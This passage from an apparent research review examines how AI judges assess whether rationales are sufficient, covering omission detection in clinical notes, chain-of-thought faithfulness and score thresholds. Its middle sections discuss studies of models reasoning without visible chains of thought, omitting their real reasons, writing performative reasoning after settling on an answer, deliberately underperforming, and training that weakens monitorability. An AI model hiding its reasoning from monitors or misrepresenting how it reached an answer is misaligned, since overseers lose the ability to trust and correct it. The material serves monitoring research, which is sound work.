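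The largest of these models has 26 billion parameters and ran in a compressed form, so the results may not apply to the best judges. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested three stronger models from 2025: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical version. The judges saw each solution up to that step and had to say whether the step followed. They flagged 83% to 95% of the altered steps and 10% to 30% of the original ones.

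The judges had more trouble finding the bad step in a whole solution. They reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40% to 55% of the intact ones. They penalized deletions much less, and their average coverage scores stayed near 3 out of 4 even when 70% of the middle steps were missing.

Model judges can notice missing premises in favourable conditions. The model o4-mini did well with the incomplete sets of medical axioms, where each deletion was certain to make the set insufficient. Random deletions from a mathematical solution may leave it sufficient.

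### Missing facts in clinical notes

The most detailed experiment on omissions concerns medical records. AI scribes draft a doctor's notes from conversations with patients, and other models often check the notes against the transcripts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these judges notice omissions. It measures the completeness of notes, which is different from the sufficiency of a rationale, because a note that fails to mention an allergy is incomplete even if nothing else in it depends on the allergy.

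They built 500 damaged notes, each with one known error and an undamaged version for comparison. They removed a fact that the transcript establishes from 298 of the notes and added or altered something in the other 202. About a third of the facts in the undamaged notes appeared in more than one place, and 44% of the attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed a later check, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. Anyone who tests a judge by deleting sentences from rationales should run the same check, because the deleted premise may still appear elsewhere in the text.

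Fox and colleagues built eight judges from one model in the GPT family. The judges differed in whether they had to check for completeness as well as accuracy, whether they replied with a verdict or a score, and whether they gave one opinion or combined eight opinions. The main measure, paired discrimination, was how often a judge scored the damaged note below the undamaged version, counting ties as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5.

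The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on notes with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on notes with omissions. The omission result is especially poor because users normally have no undamaged version for comparison. When judging single notes, the best of the judges that gave scores caught 8.3% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the undamaged ones. The judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness caught about 41% of the notes with omissions but wrongly flagged 32% of the undamaged ones.

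A Gemini judge showed the same difference between omissions and other errors, but it did better than the GPT judges on single notes. It caught about a fifth of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged under 4% of the undamaged ones. The low detection rates therefore depend partly on the model and its settings. The GPT judges had to answer without first reasoning at length, whereas the Gemini model's reasoning could not be switched off.

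People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors. The task and texts were different, so this is only weak evidence.

It is hard to predict how these results would carry over to rationales. A missing premise should be easier to notice in a rationale, because it leaves a gap that a judge can find by trying to follow the reasoning to the answer. But the task should also be harder because a sufficiency judge often has to work out for itself what should be there, whereas the clinical judges had a transcript that contained the missing fact.

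### Why an omission is hard to see

Fox and colleagues propose that an omission, such as a missing allergy, leaves no text for the judge to point at, whereas the judge can check an invented examination finding against the transcript.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. A simple program could solve the task by comparing the lines, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of only 71%.

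The same models were much better at finding insertions than omissions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick scored about 99% at finding Harry Potter lines inserted into poems, but 74%, 30% and 33%, respectively, at finding lines missing from poems.

Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deleted lines because of the attention mechanism, through which each position in a text draws information from other positions. A deleted line leaves no position to draw from. To test this, they put a "missing line" marker in each gap. Claude's average score rose from 67% to 83%, and Llama's from 40% to 62%.

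These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. The marker also shows where each gap is and how many there are, which would help a human reader too. A line about Harry Potter stands out in an old poem, while a poem missing a line may still read perfectly well. The difficulty isn't absolute either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95% on the number sequences when it could reason first. Fu and colleagues also stress that they tested only simple deletions, and that missing reasoning steps are subtler.

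*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gives a more general argument that doesn't depend on how models work. Suppose a reviewer checking a list of acceptable answers can tell with perfect accuracy whether any given answer belongs on it. The reviewer can remove every wrong entry by going through the list, but to find a missing entry, they must first think of it. A reviewer who can't try every possibility can therefore still notice an omission, but can never be certain that nothing is missing.

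This limit is less severe for rationales than it looks, because a reader who derives the answer from the stated premises has shown that nothing necessary is missing, without having to imagine every possible gap. But the limit applies fully to the weaker form of sufficiency, since a diagnostic rationale can omit a finding that counts against the diagnosis.

### Remedies that change the question and remedies that change the task

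If omissions are hard to notice because the text contains nothing to point to, rewording the question should help judges little, and giving them something specific to look for should help more. Fox and colleagues tested both predictions.

Changing the question helped only slightly. Telling the judge to check completeness as well as accuracy raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.05 on average, and so did asking for a score instead of a verdict. Combining eight opinions added about 0.04. Voting helps little when a judge misses an omission for the same reason every time. With all three changes, paired discrimination reached only 0.63.

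Rewording the prompts had mixed results. One judge already in commercial use had a prompt stating that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line didn't help, but adding an instruction to report omissions raised the detection rate from 13% to 26%, with the false-alarm rate unchanged at 12%. The judge still had trouble telling damaged notes from undamaged ones. Fox and colleagues also used software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better, but the gains disappeared on notes it hadn't used in the search.

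Instructions can also reduce accuracy. Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before replying. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This was one prompt on one small model, so other instructions may work better.

Changing the task helped more. Fox and colleagues built a system that first lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It then grades each fact by how serious its absence would be, checks whether the note contains it, and flags the note if any critical fact is missing. A second method combines the listing and checking in one prompt, which the rewriting software had produced. This prompt worked poorly until the model could carry out the instructions by reasoning at length before scoring the note.

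| Method | Notes with omissions caught | Undamaged notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best scored judge with an open question | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate list, then a check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method missed most of the damaged notes, but some of those misses would not count against a sufficiency judge. In 57 of the 293 notes with omissions used for these figures, Fox and colleagues had removed the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement elsewhere. A doctor may need the fact under the right heading, but a reader of a rationale can use a premise wherever it appears. The first method detected none of these 57 omissions and the second detected four. Excluding these notes, the detection rates would be about 31% and 44%.

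A further experiment helps explain why the separate list worked. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge a list of facts but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. When a judge had to mark each fact as present or absent, discrimination reached 0.79. Having the list therefore accounts for 0.06 of the 0.22 gain, and the separate verdicts account for the rest.

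Averaging those verdicts loses much of the benefit. Undamaged notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the percentage. At the same false-alarm rate of about 2%, flagging notes whose average fell below a cutoff caught 7.6% of the damaged notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. Averaging over the steps of a rationale can hide a missing premise in the same way.

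The evidence for the single prompt is weaker. An ordinary prompt had the same paired discrimination, 0.67, when the model could reason for equally long, so the extra reasoning may explain much of the improvement. The single prompt gave nearly all undamaged notes a perfect score, which made it easy to set a cutoff, but Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the ordinary prompt would do the same. Extra reasoning also improved the detection of added and altered content, so it didn't close the gap between the two kinds of error.

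The researchers also chose cutoffs or rules for both methods after seeing some of the results, and these worked less well on notes from commercial scribes. The first method flagged 22% of the notes that a review panel had cleared, and the second flagged 44%. Some of those flags may have been correct, because the panel could have missed problems. With a new cutoff, the second method caught 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission and flagged 5% of the cleared notes.

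To use this approach for rationales, someone has to decide what to list. For the dose question, that would be the dose per kilogram and the reduction for poor kidney function. A judge could write the list before seeing the rationale, much as the clinical system lists facts before seeing the note. But a problem may have several valid solutions. The puzzles in Wu and colleagues' benchmark have between two and 19 proofs each, and a judge using a list based on one proof would fail a rationale that correctly used another. The list works best when there is only one reasonable way to reach the answer, or when the judge can make a separate list for each way.

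Jain and Garimella ask a model to name what is missing from a text, then check that it is missing. One of their examples, which tests whether a text contains enough information to answer a question, also shows a model filling in missing information. The question was whether Hilton would expand its NoMad hotels abroad as quickly as two of its other brands. The text described Hilton's purchase of a stake in the company behind NoMad, but not how fast the other brands had grown. Under a competing method, which treats a text as sufficient if a model can answer from it, the model answered "yes" and supported this with facts from outside the text. Jain and Garimella's method identified the other brands' timelines as missing.

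Naming what is missing probably works better here than in clinical notes because the question indicates what the text should contain. A question that compares three hotel brands calls for information about all three, but if a clinical note omits an allergy the patient mentioned, nothing in the note suggests the omission. A rationale resembles the hotel case because its question and answer together limit what could be missing.

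The check can reject a gap that isn't there, but it can't find a real gap that the model missed. Listing the required premises has a similar weakness, because the judge won't check a premise that isn't listed. But the list makes the judge consider each listed premise, even if the rationale reads smoothly without it.

Jain and Garimella also compared the gaps their method identified with the documented reasons why certain texts were insufficient. A model rated the match at 4.02 out of 5, against 3.89 for two simpler methods. The difference is small, so most of the method's advantage seems to come from better verdicts rather than better explanations.

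### Judges and fluent reasoning

A judge may also respond to how a rationale reads. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked judges whether answers were correct, first with the answer alone and then with the reasoning of the model that wrote it. On a set of factual questions, only 23% of the answers were correct. The table shows the judges' error rates, calculated from the published figures:

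| Judge | Wrong answers passed: answer only | Wrong answers passed: with reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only | Right answers rejected: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

When the judges saw the reasoning behind answers from Qwen3-8B, a small model, the weakest judge accepted answers much more readily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter and rejected most of the wrong answers, but also nearly half of the right ones. When the reasoning came from the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge accepted more answers. Tu and colleagues suspect that the better-written reasoning made wrong answers more convincing. The judges had to reply without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to mislead.

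This experiment measured whether judges recognise correct answers, but a rationale can be sufficient even when its answer is wrong. For example, one question asked when Toyota first came to the United States. The reference answer was 1957, but the model answered 1958, reasoning that the first Toyota sold there was a 1958 Toyopet. A reader who accepts this premise, and takes "came to" to mean "was first sold in", can reach 1958, so a judge of sufficiency could rightly accept the rationale.

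Tu and colleagues' next experiment is more relevant to sufficiency. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days. Nearly all the judges then passed fewer answers. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 49% to 18% when the statements came at the beginning and to 39% when they came at the end. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24% to 1% or 2%. The original reasoning was still there in full, so apart from the distraction, a reader could follow it to the answer as easily as before.

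A judge of correctness might have some reason to treat stray remarks as a sign of confusion, but a judge of sufficiency has no reason to count them against a rationale. Developers can test for this mistake by adding stray remarks to rationales that people have already found sufficient and seeing whether the judge's verdicts change.

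## Why a sufficient rationale may not show how a model reached its answer

Even a judge that avoids all of these mistakes can establish only that a rationale is enough for its reader. People often also want to know whether the model reached its answer by that reasoning. Safety researchers who read chains of thought for signs of harmful plans need to know this, and so does a doctor wondering whether a model will get the next patient's dose right.

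One argument for trusting a model's stated reasoning goes from sufficiency to faithfulness in two premises:

1. The text is sufficient for the answer.
2. The task was too hard for the model to solve without written reasoning.
3. Therefore, the text shows the reasoning that the model used.

The first premise can't support the conclusion alone, because a model could satisfy it by copying 600 mg from an old chart and then writing out the complete dose rationale. The second premise is meant to exclude such cases. If the model had to work out the answer in writing, and the writing contains a full derivation, then the model probably used that derivation.

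Even together, the premises don't guarantee the conclusion. Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers below 1,000 with some property. It tests them one by one in writing, gets a total, and then adds a short algebraic proof of the same total. The model needed to write to reach its answer, and the proof is a sufficient rationale, but the answer came from the counting. The premises show at most that the reasoning is somewhere in the text. This weaker conclusion may be enough for a safety researcher looking for a harmful plan, but it still depends on the second premise.

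### The case that hard tasks require written reasoning

A standard language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before writing that token. For a longer calculation, it can write down intermediate results and use them as input for later tokens, much as a person uses paper for long multiplication.

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (July 2025), by Emmons and other co-authors, argues that when a task is hard enough, the model can't do the computation without its chain of thought, so it has to reveal its reasoning there. Emmons and colleagues rely on this argument when they restrict coverage scores to hard tasks.

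Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, provide some support by measuring how much each step of a chain of thought changes where the model ends up:

importance of a step = P(same final answer | text including the step) − P(same final answer | text before the step)

They estimated these probabilities by having the model continue 50 times from each point. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. When small Qwen3 models answered hard competition problems, almost every response contained a consequential step. Fewer responses did on easier problems.

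Du and colleagues also gave one of these models 100 anecdotes whose authors most people considered to be in the wrong. In 37% of cases, the model answered that the author was *not* in the wrong. This rose to 95% when the prompt hinted at that answer. The hint also reduced the share of responses containing a consequential step from 58% to 15%. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but the hint had mostly determined the answer beforehand.

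### Hard problems solved without written reasoning

The argument depends on what counts as hard, and this is changing quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. In December 2026, it reported that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model had weakened (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some had weakened faster than they had expected.

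One test measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working, with difficulty estimated as the time a strong competition student would need. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

This affects which benchmarks can support the second premise. Emmons and colleagues scored coverage on four benchmarks, including AIME, an American competition that gives students three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each on average. By this rough comparison, a typical AIME problem would be beyond the six-minute limit but well within the 40-minute one. A high coverage score on AIME may therefore have been decent evidence of faithfulness for the earlier models but not for GPT-6 Astra.

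OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the change to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Jeffrey Wang and other researchers at OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. Since lowering perplexity is the main aim of pretraining, developers may weaken the second premise just by building better models.

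Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times. If so, it can do more operations in sequence before it has to write anything, which weakens the original argument for the second premise for this model.

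Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what to write in its chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported low controllability scores, from 0.1% to 15.4%. AISI has since found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A model with this skill could omit its real reason for an answer and still write enough for a reader to reach that answer. But AISI's tests used explicit instructions, so we don't know how often models do this unprompted.

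These results show only that we can no longer infer from a problem's difficulty that a model needed to write out its reasoning. They don't show that a model ignores its chain of thought when it writes one, since it may use one it doesn't need, just as someone who can do a sum mentally may still use paper.

Testers can check the second premise by giving a model the same questions with and without written reasoning. Suppose it solves 90 of 100 questions with written reasoning and 60 without it. At least 30 of its 90 correct answers depended on writing, and the argument from sufficiency to faithfulness should be limited to those answers. Testers should repeat the attempts, because a model can fail once by chance. They also have to assume the model is trying, because a model that deliberately did badly without writing would seem to need its chain of thought.

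### Text written after the answer has settled

Another way to test the argument is to examine a model's internal state while it writes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, did this with nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step, they used the logit lens, which converts the internal state into probabilities for the next word. They counted the model as committed to the correct answer when the logit lens gave that answer a probability above 30%, and checked whether the text had stated it yet.

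Commitment and text matched on only 61.9% of steps, on average. A mismatch isn't necessarily suspicious, because a person who works out 600 mg shortly before writing it down would also produce one. But Li and colleagues classified 58% of about 168,000 mismatches as cases where the readout had stopped changing while the model kept writing what looked like reasoning.

That percentage may include some other cases. The classification requires a mismatch during which the readout barely changes, which could also happen if the text has stated the answer but the readout never detects it. The researchers got better evidence by replacing the text of these steps, which reduced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced accuracy more.

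They also cut chains short and made the models answer from what was left. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they cut at one of these steps than at a random step. This fits the idea that the models had already settled on an answer, but if such steps tend to come late, cutting there also keeps more useful reasoning.

Someone who read only the chains of thought would miss most of the mismatches detected with the internal readout. Three language models that saw only this text agreed well with each other. They labelled 82% of the cases they inspected as premature convergence, where a model locks onto the answer at least two steps before stating it, but premature convergence made up only 1.4% of the mismatches detected with the readout. Agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that they know what happened inside a model.

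If a model reveals its reasoning when it needs to write, its text and commitment should match best on the tasks where writing helps most. Li and colleagues found the opposite, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the second premise. Across 35 combinations of model and task, the correlation between the match and the accuracy gained by writing was −0.42. One planning task accounts for much of this, and the rank correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. On that task, a 32-billion-parameter model answered 98.3% of questions correctly, but its text and commitment matched on only about a third of steps.

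The study tracks only when the correct answer becomes detectable, not how the model derived it, and it uses models much smaller than the leading ones. But it shows that a chain of thought can improve a model's accuracy and still be a poor record of when the model reached its answer.

### Steps that look important and steps that matter

Even when a model uses its written reasoning, a reader may not be able to tell which parts affected the answer. In one geometry solution that Du and colleagues examined, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, in sentences that look equally important on the page. The first had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. In the second, the model flagged the coordinates of a particular point. It then found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

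Du and colleagues tested whether judges could do better. They asked four Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to rate the importance of each step in a small model's solutions. Only about 2% of the steps were consequential. The measured importance is an estimate, so even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with it. The researchers therefore calculated the highest score that this noise would allow. The best judge scored about a ninth of that maximum on problems like those used to train the other systems in the study, and about a sixth on problems from a separate competition.

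Those other systems were models specially trained to predict a step's importance from the text. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in solutions with wrong answers, compared with only 8% to 16% in solutions with correct answers. This may be partly because the small model often produced a wrong answer abruptly at the end, which makes the decisive step easy to find. In correct solutions, it seems much harder to tell from the text which step mattered.

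The judges could still be good at judging sufficiency, because a reader may need a step that has no measured importance. Suppose a model would state the rule of halving the dose for poor kidney function no matter how its rationale began. Its chance of reaching 600 mg is then close to 100% before it writes the rule, so the rule scores about zero for importance. But a patient reading the rationale still needs the rule to work out the 600 mg dose. Du and colleagues make the same point about logical expressions, where a strong model may be certain to get the right answer even though each step is logically necessary.

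For the same reason, a chain of thought may help produce the answer even if it has no consequential steps. Each of the 50 continuations contains its own reasoning, so they may all succeed because the model reliably writes what it needs. Du and colleagues found that larger models, and models allowed to reason at length, more often had a good chance of success from the first step. They describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins, but the measurement can't distinguish a model that already has the answer from one that will reliably work it out in writing.

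### Rewarding a model for sufficient rationales

A developer might try to improve rationales by rewarding a model during training whenever a sufficiency judge gives its chain of thought a high score. The model could earn more reward by writing down more of the reasoning it uses, or by settling on an answer as before and then writing a textbook derivation. Both texts are sufficient, so the judge's scores give the first no advantage, and training will tend to favour whichever is easier to produce.

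A model could also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. If a judge overlooks missing steps but marks down clumsy ones, the model can avoid losing marks by writing smoothly and leaving out anything difficult. Li and colleagues warn that systems that reward individual steps may similarly end up rewarding fluent writing produced after the model has settled on its answer. If coverage rose after such training, it would be hard to tell whether the rise reflected fuller reasoning or just text that suits the judge.

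The available evidence is about rewards for things other than sufficiency. Anwar and colleagues worked with a model whose chains of thought had become harder to monitor after training against a monitor, and a sufficiency reward might do similar damage. OpenAI accidentally let the reward depend on the chain of thought while training some of its models, but concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused.

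Training can also help. Anwar and colleagues rewarded chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output, without using a judge. Their measure is mutual information, which can be written as:

information = uncertainty about the output given the question − uncertainty given the question and the chain of thought

This made the chains of thought easier to monitor in all three damaged models tested, including the one trained against a monitor. In models without such damage, it made unsafe responses easier to predict from the chain of thought and made the chain more relevant to the final answer.

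But a chain of thought can have high mutual information with the output without being a sufficient rationale. One that contained only "600 mg" would remove all uncertainty about the output and give a reader no reasons. A developer who wants both high mutual information and sufficiency would need to test separately for answer leakage and keep at least one sufficiency judge out of training so that its scores remain meaningful.

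### Checking a rationale on its merits

For many purposes, it doesn't matter how the model got its answer. Mathematicians often publish a proof that looks nothing like the way they found the result, and this doesn't make the proof any weaker. Similarly, when the model copied 600 mg from an old chart, a doctor can still look up the two rules in its rationale, confirm that both apply to the patient, and do the multiplication. If each step is correct, 600 mg is the right dose, even though the model misrepresented where the number came from.

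This reply seems right when the rationale is strictly sufficient and the reader can verify the premises. But such a rationale justifies accepting only that answer, not trusting the model in general. If the model copies doses from old charts, it will give the wrong dose when a patient's weight or kidney function has changed since the last visit, and a reader can't foresee that error from a correct rationale for today's dose.

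The reply also works less well for the weaker form of sufficiency, because a diagnostic rationale can omit a finding that points the other way. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia because of a note in the file that a senior colleague suspects it. The model lists only the findings that fit and leaves out the clear chest X-ray. A doctor would have to go back to the patient's file to find the X-ray.

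## Choosing the score at which a rationale passes

A judge is of little use to a doctor who still checks every rationale against the patient's file. People therefore tend to use the judge's score to decide which rationales to review, which requires choosing a threshold. A coverage score of 3 out of 4 means that most of the reasoning is present, but whether the rationale should pass depends on the consequences if it is bad and on how much time the reviewers have.

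### Counting the errors and their costs

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 rationales from 0 to 100, and 100 of them are insufficient. Rationales that score below a threshold go to a reviewer. At a threshold of 50, the judge has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Raising the threshold to 70 increases the detection rate to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 20%.

| | Threshold 50 | Threshold 70 |
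|---|---|---|
| Insufficient rationales flagged | 60 | 80 |
| Sufficient rationales flagged | 45 | 180 |
| All flagged rationales | 105 | 260 |
| Share of flags that are right | 57% | 31% |
| Insufficient rationales that pass | 40 | 20 |
| Share of passed rationales that are insufficient | 4.5% | 2.7% |

A false-alarm rate of 20% on 900 sufficient rationales produces 180 false alarms, more than twice the number of correct flags.

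Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 catches 20 more insufficient rationales and adds 135 false alarms, or 6.75 for each extra catch. It is therefore worth doing if missing an insufficient rationale does more than 6.75 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is almost certainly true for drug doses but may not be for hints in a homework app.

The answer also depends on how common insufficient rationales are:

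extra false alarms per extra catch = (rise in false-alarm rate / rise in detection rate) × (number sufficient / number insufficient)

Here the ratio is (0.15 / 0.20) × (900 / 100), or 6.75. If half of the rationales were insufficient, it would be 0.75, and the higher threshold would be an easy choice. If only 1% were insufficient, it would be about 74. Two hospital departments could use the same judge and agree on how serious each kind of error is, yet need different thresholds because one receives a larger share of insufficient rationales.

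A common shortcut is to choose the threshold with the highest Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J for evaluating judges because it doesn't depend on how common each kind of case is. That makes J useful for comparing judges but poor for choosing a threshold. In the example, J is 0.55 at the lower threshold and 0.60 at the higher one. If we choose the higher threshold for that reason, we are treating a missed insufficient rationale as nine times as bad as a false alarm, because there are nine sufficient rationales for each insufficient one. With a different mix of rationales, we would be assuming a different ratio.

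Some real judges are far stricter than either threshold in the example. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, used a judge to look for medical answers that were too definite for the information available. It caught every answer that a majority of three clinicians considered unsafe, but it also flagged 45% of the others. At those rates, it would flag 505 of the example's 1,000 invented rationales, and about 80% of those flags would be wrong. It could still be useful as a first screen, as long as nobody treated the share it flags as the share that is bad.

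### Estimating how many rationales are insufficient

The invented judge flags 10.5% of the batch at the lower threshold and 26% at the higher one, although 10% of the rationales are insufficient. If the error rates are known, the correction introduced earlier recovers the true share by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This gives (0.105 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 10% at the lower threshold and (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 10% at the higher one. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

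In practice, the error rates are estimated from a limited number of rationales that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this. If we had measured the lower threshold's error rates on 100 labelled rationales, half of them insufficient, the 95% interval for the true share would run from 0% to roughly 20%. With 400, it would still run from about 3% to 16%.

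Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. If the rate were 8% instead of 5%, the same 105 flags would imply that only 4.8% of the rationales were insufficient. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then using the remaining effort to label whichever kind of case contributes more to the uncertainty. In this example, that means labelling more sufficient rationales, even though we want to find the insufficient ones.

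The correction divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so it becomes useless when the detection rate is barely higher. In Fox and colleagues' study of clinical notes, the two rates differed by only 1.8 percentage points for the best scored judge with an open question. A chance rise of one percentage point in the flagged share would therefore raise the estimate by more than 50 points.

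A low share of flagged cases can also be falsely reassuring. *Catching One in Five* (2026), about judges that check customer-service style transaction agents, describes a hypothetical judge that detects a fifth of the defects and never raises a false alarm. If that judge flags 10% of cases, half of all cases are defective.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled sample and on the new batch. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a judge that marked two models' answers to the same biology questions as right or wrong. Its J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's, so error rates measured on one model would have been wrong for the other. In one such comparison, reusing the error rates made the better model look worse, and the confidence interval did not reveal the error. The equivalent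 mistake for rationales would be to measure a judge's error rates on one model's writing and apply the correction to another's.

### Moving the threshold and improving the judge

Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve. Changing the threshold moves the judge along this curve, so more detection comes with more false alarms. A better judge has a higher curve. For example, a judge with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would flag 125 of the 1,000 rationales, 64% of them correctly, and miss only 20 insufficient ones. No threshold gives the original judge this combination, at least if its curve rises smoothly between the two points we know.

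The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises all the thresholds at once. It is the chance that a randomly chosen insufficient rationale scores lower than a randomly chosen sufficient one, counting ties as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

With only one pair of error rates, signal-detection theory offers a rougher check. It assumes that the scores of sufficient and insufficient rationales follow two bell curves of equal width, and measures how far apart they are. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formula:

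d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. The invented judge has a d′ of 1.9 at the lower threshold and 1.7 at the higher one. These values are close, as we would expect from one judge at two thresholds. The better judge has a d′ of 2.5.

A new prompt can seem to improve a judge when it only makes the judge more likely to flag errors. Fox and colleagues ran two nearly identical prompts on medical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors. One prompt added an instruction to check for completeness, which raised the detection rate from 88% to 97% and the false-alarm rate from 53% to 73%. The AUC was about 0.8 for both prompts, and when the researchers set each prompt's threshold to give a 10% false-alarm rate, both detected the same share of errors.

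*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when models judged whether answers to patients' questions were complete. Adding worked examples and an instruction to look for omissions raised one judge's detection rate from 27% to 68%. The published figures imply that its false-alarm rate rose from about 9% to 47%, and its AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers with any of these judges, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, which is no better than picking answers at random.

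By contrast, listing the important facts and checking each one helped the judge in Fox and colleagues' study catch several times as many omissions without raising more false alarms.

To compare two judges fairly, we need either their full curves of detection rate against false-alarm rate or their detection rates at the same false-alarm rate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a judge can detect more than another at its default threshold and still be worse at every matched false-alarm rate. They also point out that we can get a curve from a commercial model whose internals are hidden by asking it for a graded score and varying the threshold.

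### Scores that bunch together

A graded score helps only if the judge uses the range of the scale. The coverage judge gave most chains of thought the top score of 4, so the only practical passing scores are 3 and 4. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that a judge with a coarse scale gave tied scores in 67% of comparisons between two responses to the same prompt.

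Scores crowded near the threshold also cause errors when there are no exact ties. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each short science answer for ten required points. The model misjudged 4.7% of the points, but it made the wrong pass-or-fail decision on 10% of answers when the pass mark was six points, and on 3.9% when it was four. The answers contained 5.45 of the points on average, so many were close to the pass mark of six, where one mistake can change the result.

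The judge also credited 10.4% of the missing points but overlooked only 0.1% of those present, so it passed too many answers. Zhu shows that statistics calculated without labels can't reveal this imbalance. One such statistic, which people may mistake for the probability of a correct decision, was between 0.54 and 0.68 for a scorer that never made a mistake.

### A sufficiency score for clinical evidence

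*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) is the most complete attempt to turn a sufficiency score into a decision. The aim was to accept some diagnoses automatically and send the rest to a clinician. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. In most of the experiments, it played a doctor who questions a simulated patient, orders tests and submits a diagnosis.

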